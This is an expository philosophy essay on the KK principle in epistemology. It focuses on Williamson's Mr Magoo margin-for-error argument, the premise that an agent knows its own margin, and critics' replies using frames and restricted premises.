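# Must an Agent Know Its Own Margin of Error for the Case Against the KK Principle to Work?

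## The KK principle and the limits of discrimination

The KK principle, a thesis in epistemology, states in its strong form that for any proposition p, if an agent knows that p, then it knows that it knows that p. The name comes from epistemic logic, where "the agent knows that p" is written Kp and the principle is written Kp → KKp. The principle also applies to the knowledge it yields, so an agent that obeys KK and knows that it is raining also knows that it knows this, knows that it knows that it knows it, and so on without end. In *Knowing to infinity*, Fiat (2025) says that someone who has this whole series "fully" knows that p.

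The strong form has some easy counterexamples. A simple creature may know that it is snowing without having any concept of knowledge, and a person may know something without ever having wondered whether they know it. Defenders can answer the first by restricting the principle to agents that have the concept, and the second by weakening the conclusion to say that an agent that knows that p is in a position to know that it knows that p. According to *Knowledge and Its Limits* (Williamson 2002), the source of the best-known argument against KK, an agent is in a position to know something, roughly, when no obstacle blocks its path to the knowledge, so that if it has done what it can to settle the question, it does know the answer. The strong and weak forms are therefore equivalent for an agent that has already thought the question through.

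Egré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, finds a version of KK in Spinoza, who held that whoever has a true idea knows that he has one. The modern discussion began in 1962, when Jaakko Hintikka argued for KK in one of the first systems of epistemic logic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle*, Hintikka had in mind a very demanding concept of knowledge, on which an agent knows that p only if its evidence is conclusive, meaning that no further inquiry could give it a reason to stop believing p. Suppose the evidence left open the possibility that the agent does not know that p. Further inquiry might then reveal that it does not know, which would surely be a reason to stop believing p, so the evidence would not be conclusive. Hintikka did not recommend this concept. He thought that it discourages inquiry and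 sets standards that look unrealistically high, but also that many philosophers were using it.

Game theorists, logicians and computer scientists later built such principles into their models of reasoning agents. Tarnowski (2026), in *Knowing That One Believes Without Knowing That One Knows*, reports that most epistemologists now reject them, or accept them only for highly idealised agents, and he attributes much of the change to the rise of externalism about knowledge. Externalists hold that an agent may be unable to discover, by introspection and reflection, what turns its true belief into knowledge. On the reliabilist version, knowledge is roughly true belief produced by a reliable process, and an agent may not know what process produced its belief. It would then know that p but have no way of finding out that it knows.

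A stock example is the unconfident examinee, who answers questions on English history correctly but thinks he is guessing because he has forgotten the lessons that taught him the answers. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, thinks the examinee may well know the history, but concedes that an internalist can simply deny it. Externalism does not entail that KK is false, either. An externalist could require agents to know about the reliable process before their beliefs count as knowledge, and an internalist could accept that introspection has limits. Williamson wanted an argument that did not depend on verdicts about forgetful examinees, so he based one on an agent with poor eyesight.

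### Mr Magoo and the tree

Mr Magoo looks out of his window at a tree some distance off and wonders how tall it is. The tree is 666 inches tall. Magoo can see that it is not 60 or 6,000 inches tall, so he has learned something about its height by looking, but he cannot tell the height to the nearest inch. If he judged that the tree was 666 inches tall, he would be right, but he would be guessing, since for all he knows it is 665 or 667.

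Magoo's knowledge of the height is inexact, meaning that he knows it lies in some range without knowing its exact value. Perception gives people a lot of knowledge like this. They can hear roughly how loud a noise is, though rarely in exact decibels, and they can remember roughly how long a walk was, though not in steps. In an example that Tarnowski takes from Williamson's earlier work on vagueness, someone who looks round a library can know that it holds more than two hundred books and fewer than twenty thousand. The library holds an exact number of books, so only the person's knowledge of that number is inexact.

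### Safety and the margin for error

The tree is not 667 inches tall, but Magoo does not know this. One explanation appeals to safety, which says that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. Williamson introduces the idea with two balls, one at the bottom of a hole and the other balanced on the tip of a cone. Neither falls, but a slight breath of wind would have brought down the ball on the cone, so it was in danger all along. If Magoo believed that the tree was not 667 inches tall, his belief would be in similar danger of being false. Had the tree been an inch taller, he could easily have believed the same thing and been wrong.

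Such reflections lead to the margin-for-error principle, on which an agent knows that p only if p is also true in every case so similar to the actual one that the agent cannot tell them apart. To adapt the library example, suppose a room holds exactly 999 books, and a visitor judging by eye believes it holds fewer than 1,000. Her belief is true, but one more book would have made it false without her noticing, so Tarnowski denies that she knows. If she believes only that there are fewer than 2,000 books, her belief stays true in all the cases she might confuse with the actual one, and it can count as knowledge.

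Egré shows that the margin-for-error principle is stronger than safety. Safety requires only that the agent not believe p falsely in nearby cases, whereas the margin-for-error principle requires p to be true in those cases, whether or not the agent still believes it. Knowledge can be safe without any such margin when the agent discriminates well enough. Someone can know that 5 is prime although the neighbouring number 6 is not, because a competent person does not mistake 6 for a prime. Likewise, a bystander with a clear view of a child may be in no danger of being wrong about whether the child is falling, even if the child is in danger of falling.

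Williamson derives the margin-for-error principle from safety by adding a premise about poor discrimination, roughly as follows. Suppose Magoo would still believe p if the tree's height were slightly different. Then if p is false at some nearby height, he could easily have believed p falsely, so by safety he does not know p. Williamson allows that the premise about discrimination is not obvious in every case, for instance with pain, if a pain's intensity depends on what the sufferer believes about it. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that the derivation also fails for some inexact knowledge, where the quantity in question has the same value in all the close cases. So the principle is more secure for some kinds of knowledge than for others, and a distant tree is one of the most favourable examples for it.

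Williamson's argument also relies on two other assumptions, factivity and closure. Factivity is the assumption that agents can know only truths, so if the tree is 666 inches tall, nobody knows that it is not. The margin-for-error principle extends this requirement to cases close to the actual one. Closure is the assumption that an agent knows whatever follows logically from what it knows. This is false of people in general, who often overlook consequences, so Williamson assumes it only for Magoo and only for a limited set of propositions about the tree. Magoo has reflected carefully enough to draw all the relevant conclusions, and Williamson takes competent deduction to be a way of extending one's knowledge.

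### Frames

Philosophers often study these assumptions with frames, a tool that goes back to Hintikka's logic. A frame consists of a set of possible cases and a relation that determines, for each case w, the set R(w) of cases that are possible for all the agent knows in w. The agent knows that p in w exactly when p is true in every member of R(w).

On this definition, factivity holds if every case is possible from itself. Closure needs no separate condition, because whatever follows from propositions that are true throughout R(w) is also true throughout R(w). An agent in a frame therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, even those it has not worked out. Williamson compares this idealisation to the physicist's treatment of planets as point masses. He considers it harmless here because if a perfect logician with poor eyesight can be mistaken about what it knows, an imperfect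 logician with the same eyesight would hardly do better.

KK holds throughout a frame exactly when the relation is transitive, which means that if y is possible from x and z is possible from y, then z is possible from x. To see how KK fails without transitivity, let x, y and z stand in a line, with each case possible from itself and from its immediate neighbours. Only x and y are possible from x, so an agent in x knows that it is not in z. All three cases are possible from y, so an agent in y does not know that it is not in z. Since y is possible from x, an agent in x cannot rule out being in y, and so does not know that it knows it is not in z.

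The reasoning applies to any frame. Suppose transitivity fails because y is possible from x and z is possible from y, but z is not possible from x. Let p be the proposition that the agent is in one of the cases possible from x. The agent knows p in x but not in y, because p is false in z. So in x it does not know that it knows p. Conversely, suppose that in x the agent knows p without knowing that it knows p. Then there is a case y, possible from x, in which it does not know p, and so a case z, possible from y, in which p is false. Since the agent knows p in x, z is not possible from x, and the relation is not transitive.

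Limited discrimination tends to break transitivity, because small steps add up. Williamson describes a clock with a plain dial and a single hand that an observer reads from a distance. Suppose her margin of error is five minutes everywhere on the dial. At four o'clock, the most she knows is that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05, so for all she knows it is 4:03. But if it were 4:03, then for all she knew it could be as late as 4:08, and she would not know that it was 4:05 at the latest. So at four o'clock she knows that it is 4:05 at the latest, but she does not know that she knows this.

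This is a fact about a mathematical structure, and Williamson says explicitly that such structures do not refute KK until someone shows that they represent situations agents can be in. So a defender of KK can decline to describe the observer with this frame. Williamson's argument about Magoo starts from what Magoo has worked out about his own eyesight and does not rely on frames.

### Having a margin and knowing it

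Talk of Magoo's margin of error can involve three different claims. The weakest is that he has one, meaning that there is some length by which the tree could be taller or shorter and anything he knows about its height would still be true. Whether this is true depends on his eyesight, the light, his distance from the tree and how he forms his beliefs. It can be true even if he has never thought about his eyesight.

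Whether Magoo knows that he has a margin is a separate question. In a variant of the example, Williamson imagines Steven and Anna looking at a tree together. For all Anna knows, Steven is a much better judge of heights than he really is. Her ignorance doesn't narrow his margin, and Steven could be just as badly informed about his own ability.

Knowing how large his margin is would require even more of Magoo. He might be certain that he misses tiny differences but have no idea whether the limit is two inches or two feet. Williamson doubts that anybody knows this exactly, and he argues that knowledge of one's margin remains inexact even after experiments to test one's own reliability. The margin varies with the height of the tree, which the observer is trying to judge, and with the distance and the light, which the observer also has to estimate.

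An agent can know something about the size of its margin without knowing the exact size. In Williamson's example, Magoo knows, for each relevant whole number i, that if the tree's true height is i + 1 inches, he does not know enough to rule out a height of i inches. Sharon and Spectre (2008), in *Mr. Magoo's Mistake*, contrapose this conditional to make it more intuitive, so that Magoo knows that if he knows the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall. This credits him with knowing that his margin is at least an inch. He need not know its full width, which might be several feet, and Williamson remarks that a millionth of an inch would do in place of the inch. But there must be some definite length that Magoo knows to be within his margin, and a person could know that their eyesight has limits without being able to supply such a length. The known-margin premise is that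 the agent knows the margin-for-error principle that holds of its own knowledge.

Simple frames make these differences hard to see. If the clock-watcher's margin is five minutes in every case in the frame, it is five minutes in every case possible for her, so by the definition of knowledge in a frame she knows its exact size. To represent someone who is unsure of her margin, a frame must include cases in which the hand points to the same place but the margin is a little wider or narrower. Williamson thinks such frames are closer to real life but sees no obvious way to build them without arbitrary choices.

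How much this matters depends on how one argues against KK, and Tarnowski finds two approaches in Williamson's work. One applies the margin-for-error principle to all knowledge, including what agents know about their own minds. The other applies it only to knowledge of things like trees and clocks, so it also needs the known-margin premise. Does the case against KK require only that Magoo have a margin, or must he also know that he has one, and perhaps how large it is?

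## The argument that uses the agent's knowledge of its margin

In chapter 5 of *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson assumes that Magoo knows about his margin as well as having one. He uses the assumption in a short piece of reasoning, which he then repeats several hundred times. Write p(i) for "the tree is i inches tall" and K for "Magoo knows that". One round of the reasoning has four lines:

1. K¬p(i). Magoo knows that the tree is not i inches tall.
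2. K(K¬p(i) → ¬p(i+1)). Magoo knows that if he knows the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall. This is the known-margin premise.
3. KK¬p(i). Magoo knows that he knows the tree is not i inches tall. This follows from line 1 by KK.
4. K¬p(i+1). Magoo knows that the tree is not i + 1 inches tall. This follows from lines 2 and 3 by closure, since K¬p(i) and K¬p(i) → ¬p(i+1) together entail ¬p(i+1).

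Line 4 has the same form as line 1, with the height an inch greater, so it can serve as the first line of another round. Sharon and Spectre begin with Magoo's knowledge that the tree is not 3 inches tall, which he has just by looking. The first round gives him knowledge that it is not 4 inches tall, the next that it is not 5 inches tall, and after 663 rounds he knows that it is not 666 inches tall. But it is 666 inches tall, and nobody can know a falsehood. (Williamson himself begins at 0 inches, which adds three rounds and changes nothing else.)

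Each round uses the known-margin premise once, at line 2, for a different height. In the first round, Magoo must know that if he knows the tree is not 3 inches tall, it is not 4 inches tall. In the last, he must know that if he knows it is not 665 inches tall, it is not 666 inches tall. The full run therefore uses 663 instances of the premise, 663 applications of KK and 663 of closure.

The K at the start of line 2 matters. Suppose Magoo did not know his margin, though K¬p(3) → ¬p(4) was still true. Someone who knew this conditional could infer that the tree is not 4 inches tall from the fact that Magoo knows it is not 3 inches tall. Magoo could not make this inference, so he would not gain the knowledge he needs to begin the next round. Egré labels the margin principle and Magoo's knowledge of it separately, and his derivation cites only the knowledge.

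By comparison, the argument makes fairly limited use of KK. Williamson applies the principle only to propositions in the derivation, and no line has more than two Ks in a row, so Magoo never has to know that he knows that he knows anything. He also has the concept of knowledge and has already asked himself, for each height, whether he knows that the tree is not that tall, so the argument applies to the weak form of KK as well as the strong one.

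### Why Magoo should know his margin

Williamson supports line 2 by first arguing that the margin principle is true of Magoo. If the tree is i + 1 inches tall, Magoo cannot know that it is not i inches tall, because telling this by looking would require much better eyesight than his. This reasoning is the same for every value of i. Williamson then adds to the story that Magoo has reflected on the limits of his eyesight and of his ability to judge heights, and so knows these facts himself. Magoo can therefore work out the margin principle from what he knows about his eyesight, just as the reader has from a description of it.

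Williamson reads "if" in the weakest way that logic allows, to make the premise as easy to accept as possible. The conditional is then false only if the tree is i + 1 inches tall and Magoo knows that it is not i inches tall. For small values of i, Magoo can know that the conditional is true without thinking about his eyesight. When i is 3, for example, he can see that the tree is not 4 inches tall, so he knows that the conditional is true. He needs to know something about his margin only when the rounds reach heights that he cannot rule out by looking.

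Williamson keeps the premise when he extends the argument to other sources of knowledge. Someone can learn something about how many minutes ago the milk was opened by smelling it, or about how many grains of sugar went into the tea by tasting it. In each case, Williamson says, the possible answers lie on a scale with steps too small for the person to tell neighbouring answers apart, and the person can know that their discrimination has this limit. Without the claim that the person can know this, he would have shown only that inexact knowledge is common.

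Sharon and Spectre agree that the argument "clearly hinges" on the premise that Magoo knows his margin of error, though they think his reflections support it only for what he knows by looking. In *Inexact Knowledge, Margin for Error and Positive Introspection*, Dutant likewise lists this premise and KK as the two main ones and treats the rest as background.

### Choosing what to give up

The contradiction shows that at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which one. It is hard to deny that Magoo knows the tree is not 3 inches tall, or that knowledge is factive. Closure is more tempting to deny, and Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge conflicts with it. On that theory, someone who knows that p would not have believed p if p had been false. Williamson replies that philosophers usually count the conflict with closure against the theory, and he asks when deduction could ever provide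 knowledge if closure fails.

Another worry about closure is that a conclusion drawn from several premises can be less probable than any one of them. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, each ticket has a probability of 0.999999 of losing, but the probability that they all lose is 0. Perhaps each round of Magoo's reasoning adds a little doubt, and after 663 rounds there is too much for knowledge. Williamson denies that one can know a ticket will lose just because it is very likely to. He also rewrites the argument so that each deduction has a single premise, because whatever follows from one premise is at least as probable as that premise.

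In the rewritten version, let G be the margin principle: for every whole number m, if Magoo knows that the tree is not m inches tall, then it is not m + 1 inches tall. Suppose that he knows the conjunction "G, and the tree is not i inches tall". By KK, he knows that he knows it. Anyone who knows a conjunction knows both its parts, and the parts are true, so Magoo can deduce "G, and I know that the tree is not i inches tall". From this he can deduce "G, and the tree is not i + 1 inches tall", and the same reasoning then applies to i + 1. The known-margin premise is now part of the starting assumption and is carried through every step. It is also a little stronger, since Magoo must know the margin principle as a single generalisation, while the original version required him to know only each instance.

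The small steps may also bring to mind the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, although removing enough of them does. That paradox depends on the vagueness of "heap", and "know" is vague too. Williamson answers that his premises rest on Magoo's eyesight, which would not improve if someone made "know" precise by setting a very high standard for it. Magoo would also find it easier to know the conditional he needs, "if the tree is i + 1 inches tall, then I do not know that it is not i inches tall", because a higher standard makes it harder to know things and so easier not to. Dutant adds that the small step in an ordinary sorites is plausible because the word is vague, whereas in Magoo's case the step from K¬p(i) to K¬p(i+1) follows from other assumptions.

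This leaves KK and the known-margin premise, and Williamson rejects KK. He concludes that for at least one height between 3 and 665 inches, Magoo knows that the tree is not that tall but does not know that he knows it. Magoo cannot identify such a height, because to know "I know that the tree is not i inches tall, but I do not know that I know it", he would have to know the first half, which would make the second half false. Williamson suggests that this may help explain why KK is so attractive, since nobody can know of a particular case in which they are violating it.

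Rejecting KK removes the contradiction. Dutant describes a frame in which the cases are heights in whole inches, and from each height only that height and its immediate neighbours are possible. The margin principle is true in every case, so Magoo knows it. KK fails as it did for the clock-watcher. When the tree is 666 inches tall, Magoo knows that it is not 664 inches tall, but he does not know that he knows this.

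Williamson also considers an argument of the same form in which KK cannot be to blame for the contradiction. He first extends the original argument to higher orders of knowledge. To show that Magoo can know that he knows something without knowing that he knows that he knows it, Williamson supposes that Magoo knows that he knows the margin principle. He thinks that, with suitable changes to the tree and to Magoo's eyesight, such assumptions can be true for any finite number of repetitions of "knows that". He then supposes that Magoo fully knows both the margin principle and that the tree is not 0 inches tall. A person fully knows something if they know it, know that they know it, and so on without end. They therefore also fully know that they know it, without any need to assume KK. Given closure for full knowledge, the contradiction follows as before. Williamson concludes that these assumptions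 about full knowledge can never be true together.

As Goldstein notes in *Iterated Knowledge*, anyone who fully knows such a margin principle fully knows nothing about the tree's height. Defenders of KK hold that all knowledge is full knowledge. If they are right, ordinary knowledge of the margin would be enough to put Magoo in the impossible situation Williamson describes, and they can reply that Magoo never knew his margin. The argument should therefore persuade someone who is more confident that Magoo knows his margin than that KK is true.

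### A margin that Magoo does not know

Without the known-margin premise, KK and the mere fact that Magoo has a margin do not produce the contradiction, as the following frame shows. Let the cases be the whole-inch heights from 600 to 700 inches, and let every case be possible from every case, including itself. Magoo then knows exactly what is true at all 101 heights. He knows that the tree is at least 600 and at most 700 inches tall, and nothing more precise about its height.

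Factivity and closure hold in this frame, and so does KK, since whatever Magoo knows in one case he knows in all of them.

The tree is actually 666 inches tall, and Magoo has a generous margin at that height. Anything he knows would still be true if the tree were 34 inches taller or 66 inches shorter. Every instance of K¬p(i) → ¬p(i+1) is true at 666. If i is between 600 and 700, the antecedent is false because Magoo does not know that the tree is not i inches tall. For any other i, the consequent is true because i + 1 is not 666.

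One instance of the margin principle is false at 600, because the tree is 600 inches tall there and Magoo knows that it is not 599 inches tall, 599 being outside the range. Since the tree may be 600 inches tall for all Magoo knows at 666, he does not know at 666 that this instance is true.

It is also the only instance that he does not know. For i below 599 or above 700, he knows that the tree is not i + 1 inches tall, and the conditional follows. For i from 600 to 700, there is no case in which he knows that the tree is not i inches tall, so the conditional is true in every case and he knows it. If he starts from knowing that the tree is not 3 inches tall, the first 596 rounds go through, but they rule out only heights below 600 inches, which he could already rule out by looking. The 597th round needs the instance for 599, which he does not know, so the reasoning stops there. Magoo knows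 662 of the 663 instances, and his ignorance of the other one is enough to make KK consistent with everything else.

So if we replace the known-margin premise with the claim that Magoo has a margin at the tree's actual height, Williamson's conclusion no longer follows. Trying to repair the argument by requiring the margin principle to be true at every height in the frame would bring the known-margin premise back, because the agent knows whatever is true at every height, by the definition of knowledge in a frame.

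The frame shows only what follows from what, not that anyone's knowledge is like this. A viewer who could tell a 600-inch tree from a 599-inch one, but not from a 700-inch one, would be very odd. In *Inexact Knowledge with Introspection*, Bonnay and Egré regard standard frames as inadequate for agents who have inexact knowledge and can introspect, because introspection forces the relation to be transitive.

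### A lower bound is enough

The known-margin premise does not require the agent to know much about the size of its margin, though Magoo's one missing instance might suggest that the premise is very demanding. Carter (2018), in *Higher order ignorance inside the margins*, gives an example. It is 70°F in a room, and a woman there can judge the temperature to within 5 degrees either way, so the most she knows is that it is between 65°F and 75°F. Carter assumes only that there is some positive number of degrees, no greater than 5, by which she knows her judgement to be inexact, so she need not know the figure of 5 degrees itself.

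Suppose that this number is 1. Then she knows, for each n, that if she knows it is not n+1°F, it is not n°F. She starts with her knowledge that it is not 76°F. By KK she knows that she knows this, so she can deduce that it is not 75°F. Even this first conclusion is more than she can know, since 75°F lies within her margin. Repeating the reasoning, she rules out 74, 73, 72 and 71, and in the sixth step she rules out 70, the actual temperature. If she knows that her margin is at least 3 degrees, she needs only two steps, from 76 to 73 and from 73 to 70. If she knows the full 5 degrees, she can start from 80, as Carter does, and again needs only two steps.

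The argument is shorter if Magoo knows a larger lower bound on his margin, but any known positive bound leads to the same contradiction. Dutant observes that the argument would still work if Magoo's margin were always well over a tenth of an inch and he knew only that it was at least that. Getting from 3 to 666 inches takes 6,630 rounds in steps of a tenth of an inch, and 663 million in steps of a millionth of an inch, the figure Williamson mentions. No person could carry out so many deductions, so a very small bound makes the argument rely more heavily on the idealisation that Magoo has drawn every relevant conclusion. But it also makes the premise that he knows his margin very modest. To lack this knowledge, Magoo would have to doubt whether he could be wrong by a millionth of an inch about a tree on the other side of his garden.

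The bound must hold at every height the reasoning passes through. If Magoo's margin is 40 inches at some heights and 2 inches at others, knowing that it is at least an inch everywhere is enough, but knowing only that it is usually more than 30 inches is not.

People may well know more than this about their limits. Dutant and Rosenkranz (2019), in *Inexact knowledge 2.0*, argue that we can sometimes pick out exact claims that we do not know, and so have "pointed knowledge" of how inexact our knowledge is. Carter's woman would have such knowledge if she could correctly say that she does not know whether it is 73°F. The argument against KK does not require her to know exactly where her ignorance begins and ends.

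### Margins that shrink

Magoo might know that he always has some margin even if there is no length, however small, that he knows it always exceeds. This is weaker than knowing a lower bound on his margin. Carter's argument requires a particular bound that the woman knows to be within her margin, so it would not be enough for her to know that there is some bound or other at each temperature.

Goldstein explores this possibility with a tree that looks 100 feet tall and is 100 feet tall. The viewer's margin of error is always half the distance between the tree's height and 80 feet, so she knows that the tree is at least 90 feet tall. If it were 90 feet tall, she would know only that it was at least 85, and if it were 85, only that it was at least 82.5. At 100 feet, then, she knows that she knows it is at least 85, and knows that she knows that she knows it is at least 82.5. Each further iteration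 of knowledge lowers the minimum height by half as much as the one before. The reductions of 10, 5, 2.5 feet and so on always add up to less than 20, so she has every iteration of knowledge that the tree is over 80 feet tall.

KK still fails in this example, because the viewer knows that the tree is at least 90 feet tall without knowing that she knows it. But Goldstein notes that knowledge of a variable margin is compatible with KK, and a small change to the earlier frame shows how. Let the cases be all the heights strictly between 80 and 120 feet, including fractions, and let each be possible from every other. KK holds for the same reason as before, but now no case lies at the edge of the range, because 80 and 120 feet are excluded. At 81 feet the margin is one foot, and at 80.01 feet it is a hundredth of a foot. The viewer has a margin in every case, and therefore knows that she has one.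 But she cannot repeat Magoo's reasoning with any fixed length, because every length is greater than her margin at heights close enough to 80 feet.

Williamson considers a conception of safety that behaves in the same way. On this conception, one is safe from leaving a region if every point within some distance, however tiny, belongs to the region. A ball on the tip of a cone would count as stable if it sat in a dent, no matter how shallow. Safety of this kind iterates freely, because if every point within a distance c is in the region, then every point within half that distance is safely in the region. Williamson objects that this is rarely the kind of safety people need. A small child on a clifftop is not safe just because there is some tiny gap between her and the drop. If she needs a gap of three feet and stands four feet away, she is safe, but she is only two feet from a spot where she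 would not be, so she is not safely safe. He thinks knowledge, too, requires a margin of some definite size.

Goldstein concedes that shrinking margins come very close to having no margin at all. With such margins, a viewer looking at a tree 80.000000001 feet tall would know that it was over 80 feet tall, which would require implausibly sharp eyesight. Someone who knew only that they had some margin could not rule out having this ability. Most people can surely rule it out, which gives them a lower bound on their margin.

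Margins cannot keep shrinking if the quantity comes in whole units. In another of Goldstein's examples, someone glimpses a calendar on which an exam seems to be marked for February 27. Two different dates are at least a day apart, so a margin that includes any other date must be at least one day. If the person knows that they have some such margin whatever the date is, they know that it is at least one day, and Williamson's argument can proceed a day at a time.

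## Replies that limit the premise to one source of knowledge

Once Williamson's derivation passes the heights Magoo can rule out by looking, every round starts from a conclusion he has only deduced. The known-margin premise has to cover these conclusions too, but Williamson supports it only by what Magoo knows about his eyesight. Several critics accept that Magoo knows a margin principle for what he sees, but deny that it extends to what he infers.

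### Seeing and reflecting

Dokic and Égré (2009), in *Margin for error and the transparency of knowledge*, argue that Williamson treats two kinds of knowledge as one. Perceptual knowledge, written Kπ, is what Magoo knows by looking. Reflective knowledge, written K, includes what he knows about his own knowledge and what he works out from it. Magoo sees the tree but does not see the limits of his eyesight, so his knowledge of his margin is reflective. The margin limits his perceptual knowledge. They conclude that the premise should be K(Kπ¬p(i) → ¬p(i+1)), which means that Magoo knows by reflection that if he knows by looking that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall.

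They replace KK with a bridge principle, Kπp → KKπp, on which anyone who knows something by looking can know by reflection that they do. One round of the reasoning, as Egré sets it out, now goes as follows:

1. Kπ¬p(i). Magoo knows by looking that the tree is not i inches tall.
2. K(Kπ¬p(i) → ¬p(i+1)). This is the restricted premise.
3. KKπ¬p(i). This follows from line 1 by the bridge principle.
4. K¬p(i+1). This follows from lines 2 and 3 by closure for K.

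Line 4 has K where line 1 has Kπ, so the argument cannot be repeated from line 4. To repeat it, Magoo would have to know by looking that the tree is not i + 1 inches tall, and he has only deduced this. Egré compares Magoo's situation to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are equal. Similarly, Magoo can know that the tree is not a certain height without being able to see that it is not.

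On this account, the margin-for-error principle holds for perceptual knowledge, KK holds for reflective knowledge, and the two principles do not conflict. In one of Egré's formal systems, Magoo knows by reflection everything he knows by looking, but not vice versa, and the operator for perceptual knowledge, Kπ, never applies to claims about knowledge.

Josh Snyder objected to Egré that some knowledge of one's limits seems perceptual. A patient looking at an eye chart, for example, discovers that she cannot read letters below a certain size. Egré replies that her experience is visual but her judgement about it is not. She may see that a letter is either an O or a D, but she does not see, in the same sense, that she might be unable to tell them apart. Even if Snyder is right about the patient, Magoo still has to deduce line 4, and deducing something does not amount to seeing it.

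The distinction can also be built into frames without a second operator. On the standard definition, Magoo knows at 666 inches that he knows something only if he knows it at every height possible from 666. Egré describes an alternative that Denis Bonnay suggested to him, and the two develop it in *Inexact Knowledge with Introspection*. When K applies to a claim about what Magoo knows, the new rule evaluates that claim only at the actual height. KK then holds even if the accessibility relation is not transitive.

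The new rule preserves KK, but under it the known-margin premise fails in its original, single-operator form. In Dutant's frame, only a height and its immediate neighbours are possible. If the tree is 666 inches tall, Magoo knows that it is not 664 inches tall, and under the new rule he also knows that he knows it. But he does not know the conditional "if I know that it is not 664 inches tall, then it is not 665 inches tall". For all he knows, the tree is 665 inches tall, and in that case the first half of the conditional is true under the rule while the second half is false.

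### Why the premise needs some restriction

Sharon and Spectre ask what would follow if the margin principle applied to everything Magoo knows, however he came to know it. Suppose he measures a tree and finds that it is 101 inches tall. He then knows that it is not 100 inches tall. But under the unrestricted principle, he knows this only if the tree is not 101 inches tall either. Since it is 101 inches tall, he cannot know that it is not 100, and so he cannot know that it is 101. The same reasoning applies to every height, so Magoo could never come to know a tree's height by measuring it.

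Williamson does not intend his premise to apply to someone with a tape measure. He says that Magoo has no other source of relevant information at the time, and Magoo cannot find out the exact height from his window. So the example leaves the premise intact for Magoo at the window, but it shows that the premise depends on where his knowledge comes from. Sharon and Spectre point out that Williamson himself allows the margin to vary with the basis of the knowledge, so someone who sees an event may have a different margin from someone who hears it. They object that he never explains why moving from looking to deducing should leave Magoo's margin unchanged.

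Magoo must also know what his source is. Suppose a reliable friend, Ms Magee, has told him that the tree is not 50 inches tall, and he has no idea how she knows. She may have measured it, so he cannot infer that it is not 51 inches tall. The argument therefore requires Magoo to know how he knows, and KK by itself does not guarantee that he does. Sharon and Spectre mention that a defender of KK could reject the argument on this ground alone, but they do not pursue the point because in suitable cases Magoo could have this knowledge too.

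Looking and measuring differ in degree, however. In *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Imprecise Observation*, Baltag and van Benthem give the example of a bathroom scale that shows 82 kilograms and is accurate to within 0.1. Its owner learns only that he weighs between 81.9 and 82.1 kilograms. They see a gradual progression from estimates by eye, through comparisons with familiar objects, to scales and other instruments. If Magoo measured the tree, his margin would be much narrower, but he would still have one. Changing the source of knowledge can change the margin without removing it, and perhaps this is also true when an agent infers something instead of seeing it.

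Sharon and Spectre's restricted premise is essentially the same as Dokic and Égré's, and it lets Magoo infer one step beyond what he can see. Suppose 500 inches is the greatest height below the true one that he can rule out by looking. They think he can reasonably conclude that the tree is not 501 inches tall, but that going on to 502 would take him beyond his evidence. In their view, Williamson's reasoning seems compelling because it starts near the ground, where Magoo can see for himself that each conclusion is true, and because it moves one inch at a time. If he started at the limit of his vision and used the largest interval that he knew he could not discriminate, few people would let him repeat the step more than once or twice.

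### Extending the premise to inferences

A supporter of Williamson could try a premise of intermediate strength: Magoo knows that if he knows, by looking or by reflecting on what he knows by looking, that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall. This premise still excludes knowledge from tape measures and Ms Magee's testimony, but it covers every conclusion in the chain, so the contradiction returns. Sharon and Spectre reply that Magoo's poor eyesight does not support the added clause about reflection, and that a defender of KK has no reason to find this disjunctive premise more plausible than KK itself.

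Sharon and Spectre also try to discredit the disjunctive premise with a parallel argument about belief. Magoo sees a tree at the far end of a football field. He knows that any tree he can make out at a hundred yards is taller than 12 inches, and that no tree is taller than 10,000 inches. Suppose he also knows that if he believes, by looking or reflecting, that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall. He writes all his beliefs down, so he knows what they are. Since he believes that the tree is not 12 inches tall, he can deduce that it is not 13. He now knows this and therefore believes it, so he can deduce that it is not 14. If he continues to 10,000 inches, he rules out every height the tree could have, without using KK. If the premise covers only beliefs that he forms by looking, the reasoning stops after one step. Sharon and Spectre therefore blame the disjunction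 "by looking or reflecting", and suspect that it is also to blame in the argument about knowledge.

The parallel fails, I think most readers of both arguments should agree, because beliefs can be false.

The premise "If I believe that the tree is not i inches tall, then it is not i + 1 inches tall" means that Magoo never rules out a height one inch below the true one. A cautious observer might know this about beliefs he forms by looking, but he cannot know it about beliefs he forms by reasoning from the premise itself. That reasoning leads him to rule out taller heights, an inch at a time, until he rules out 665 inches for a tree of 666, which makes the premise false. The version about knowledge would remain true under the same reasoning, because if Magoo rashly concluded that the tree was not 665 inches tall, his conclusion would not be knowledge. The contradiction about belief therefore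 comes from a premise that is false for reasons that apply only to belief. It is no evidence against the disjunctive premise about knowledge, though that premise still needs some positive support.

### Learning one's margin from someone else

Cohen (2023), in *The Uncoordinated Teachers Puzzle*, argues for a restriction with an example that doesn't involve perception. Aya and Bob teach a class together. On Sunday night, Aya emails the students that there will be no quiz on Monday. Bob, who cannot reach Aya, then emails them that there will be a quiz some day that week. He adds that if they know from what Aya told them that there is no quiz on a given day, there will be none on the following day either.

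One student, Dim, reasons that the quiz cannot be on Monday, so it cannot be on Tuesday, and so on through the week. He concludes that the teachers have contradicted each other. Tim thinks the students cannot even rule out Tuesday, because they do not know that they know there is no quiz on Monday. Kim rules out only Monday and Tuesday. The teachers hold the quiz on Wednesday, and Kim is right. Bob's conditional applies only to days that the students can rule out from Aya's email alone. They can rule out Monday that way, but their knowledge about Tuesday also depends on Bob's email, so they cannot apply his conditional again to rule out Wednesday. Dim would be right only if the conditional covered days that the students could rule out by any means.

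Cohen thinks that Williamson's response to Magoo is like Tim's, and that Kim's is correct. In Cohen's version, Magoo looks at an unmarked clock showing 12:17 and sees that the minute hand does not point to 00. A friend who is an expert on perception tells him that his eyesight has a margin of error of one minute in those viewing conditions. Magoo can use this once, to infer that the hand does not point to 01. He cannot apply the margin again to this new knowledge, because it comes partly from the expert and partly from deduction, and the expert was talking only about his eyesight.

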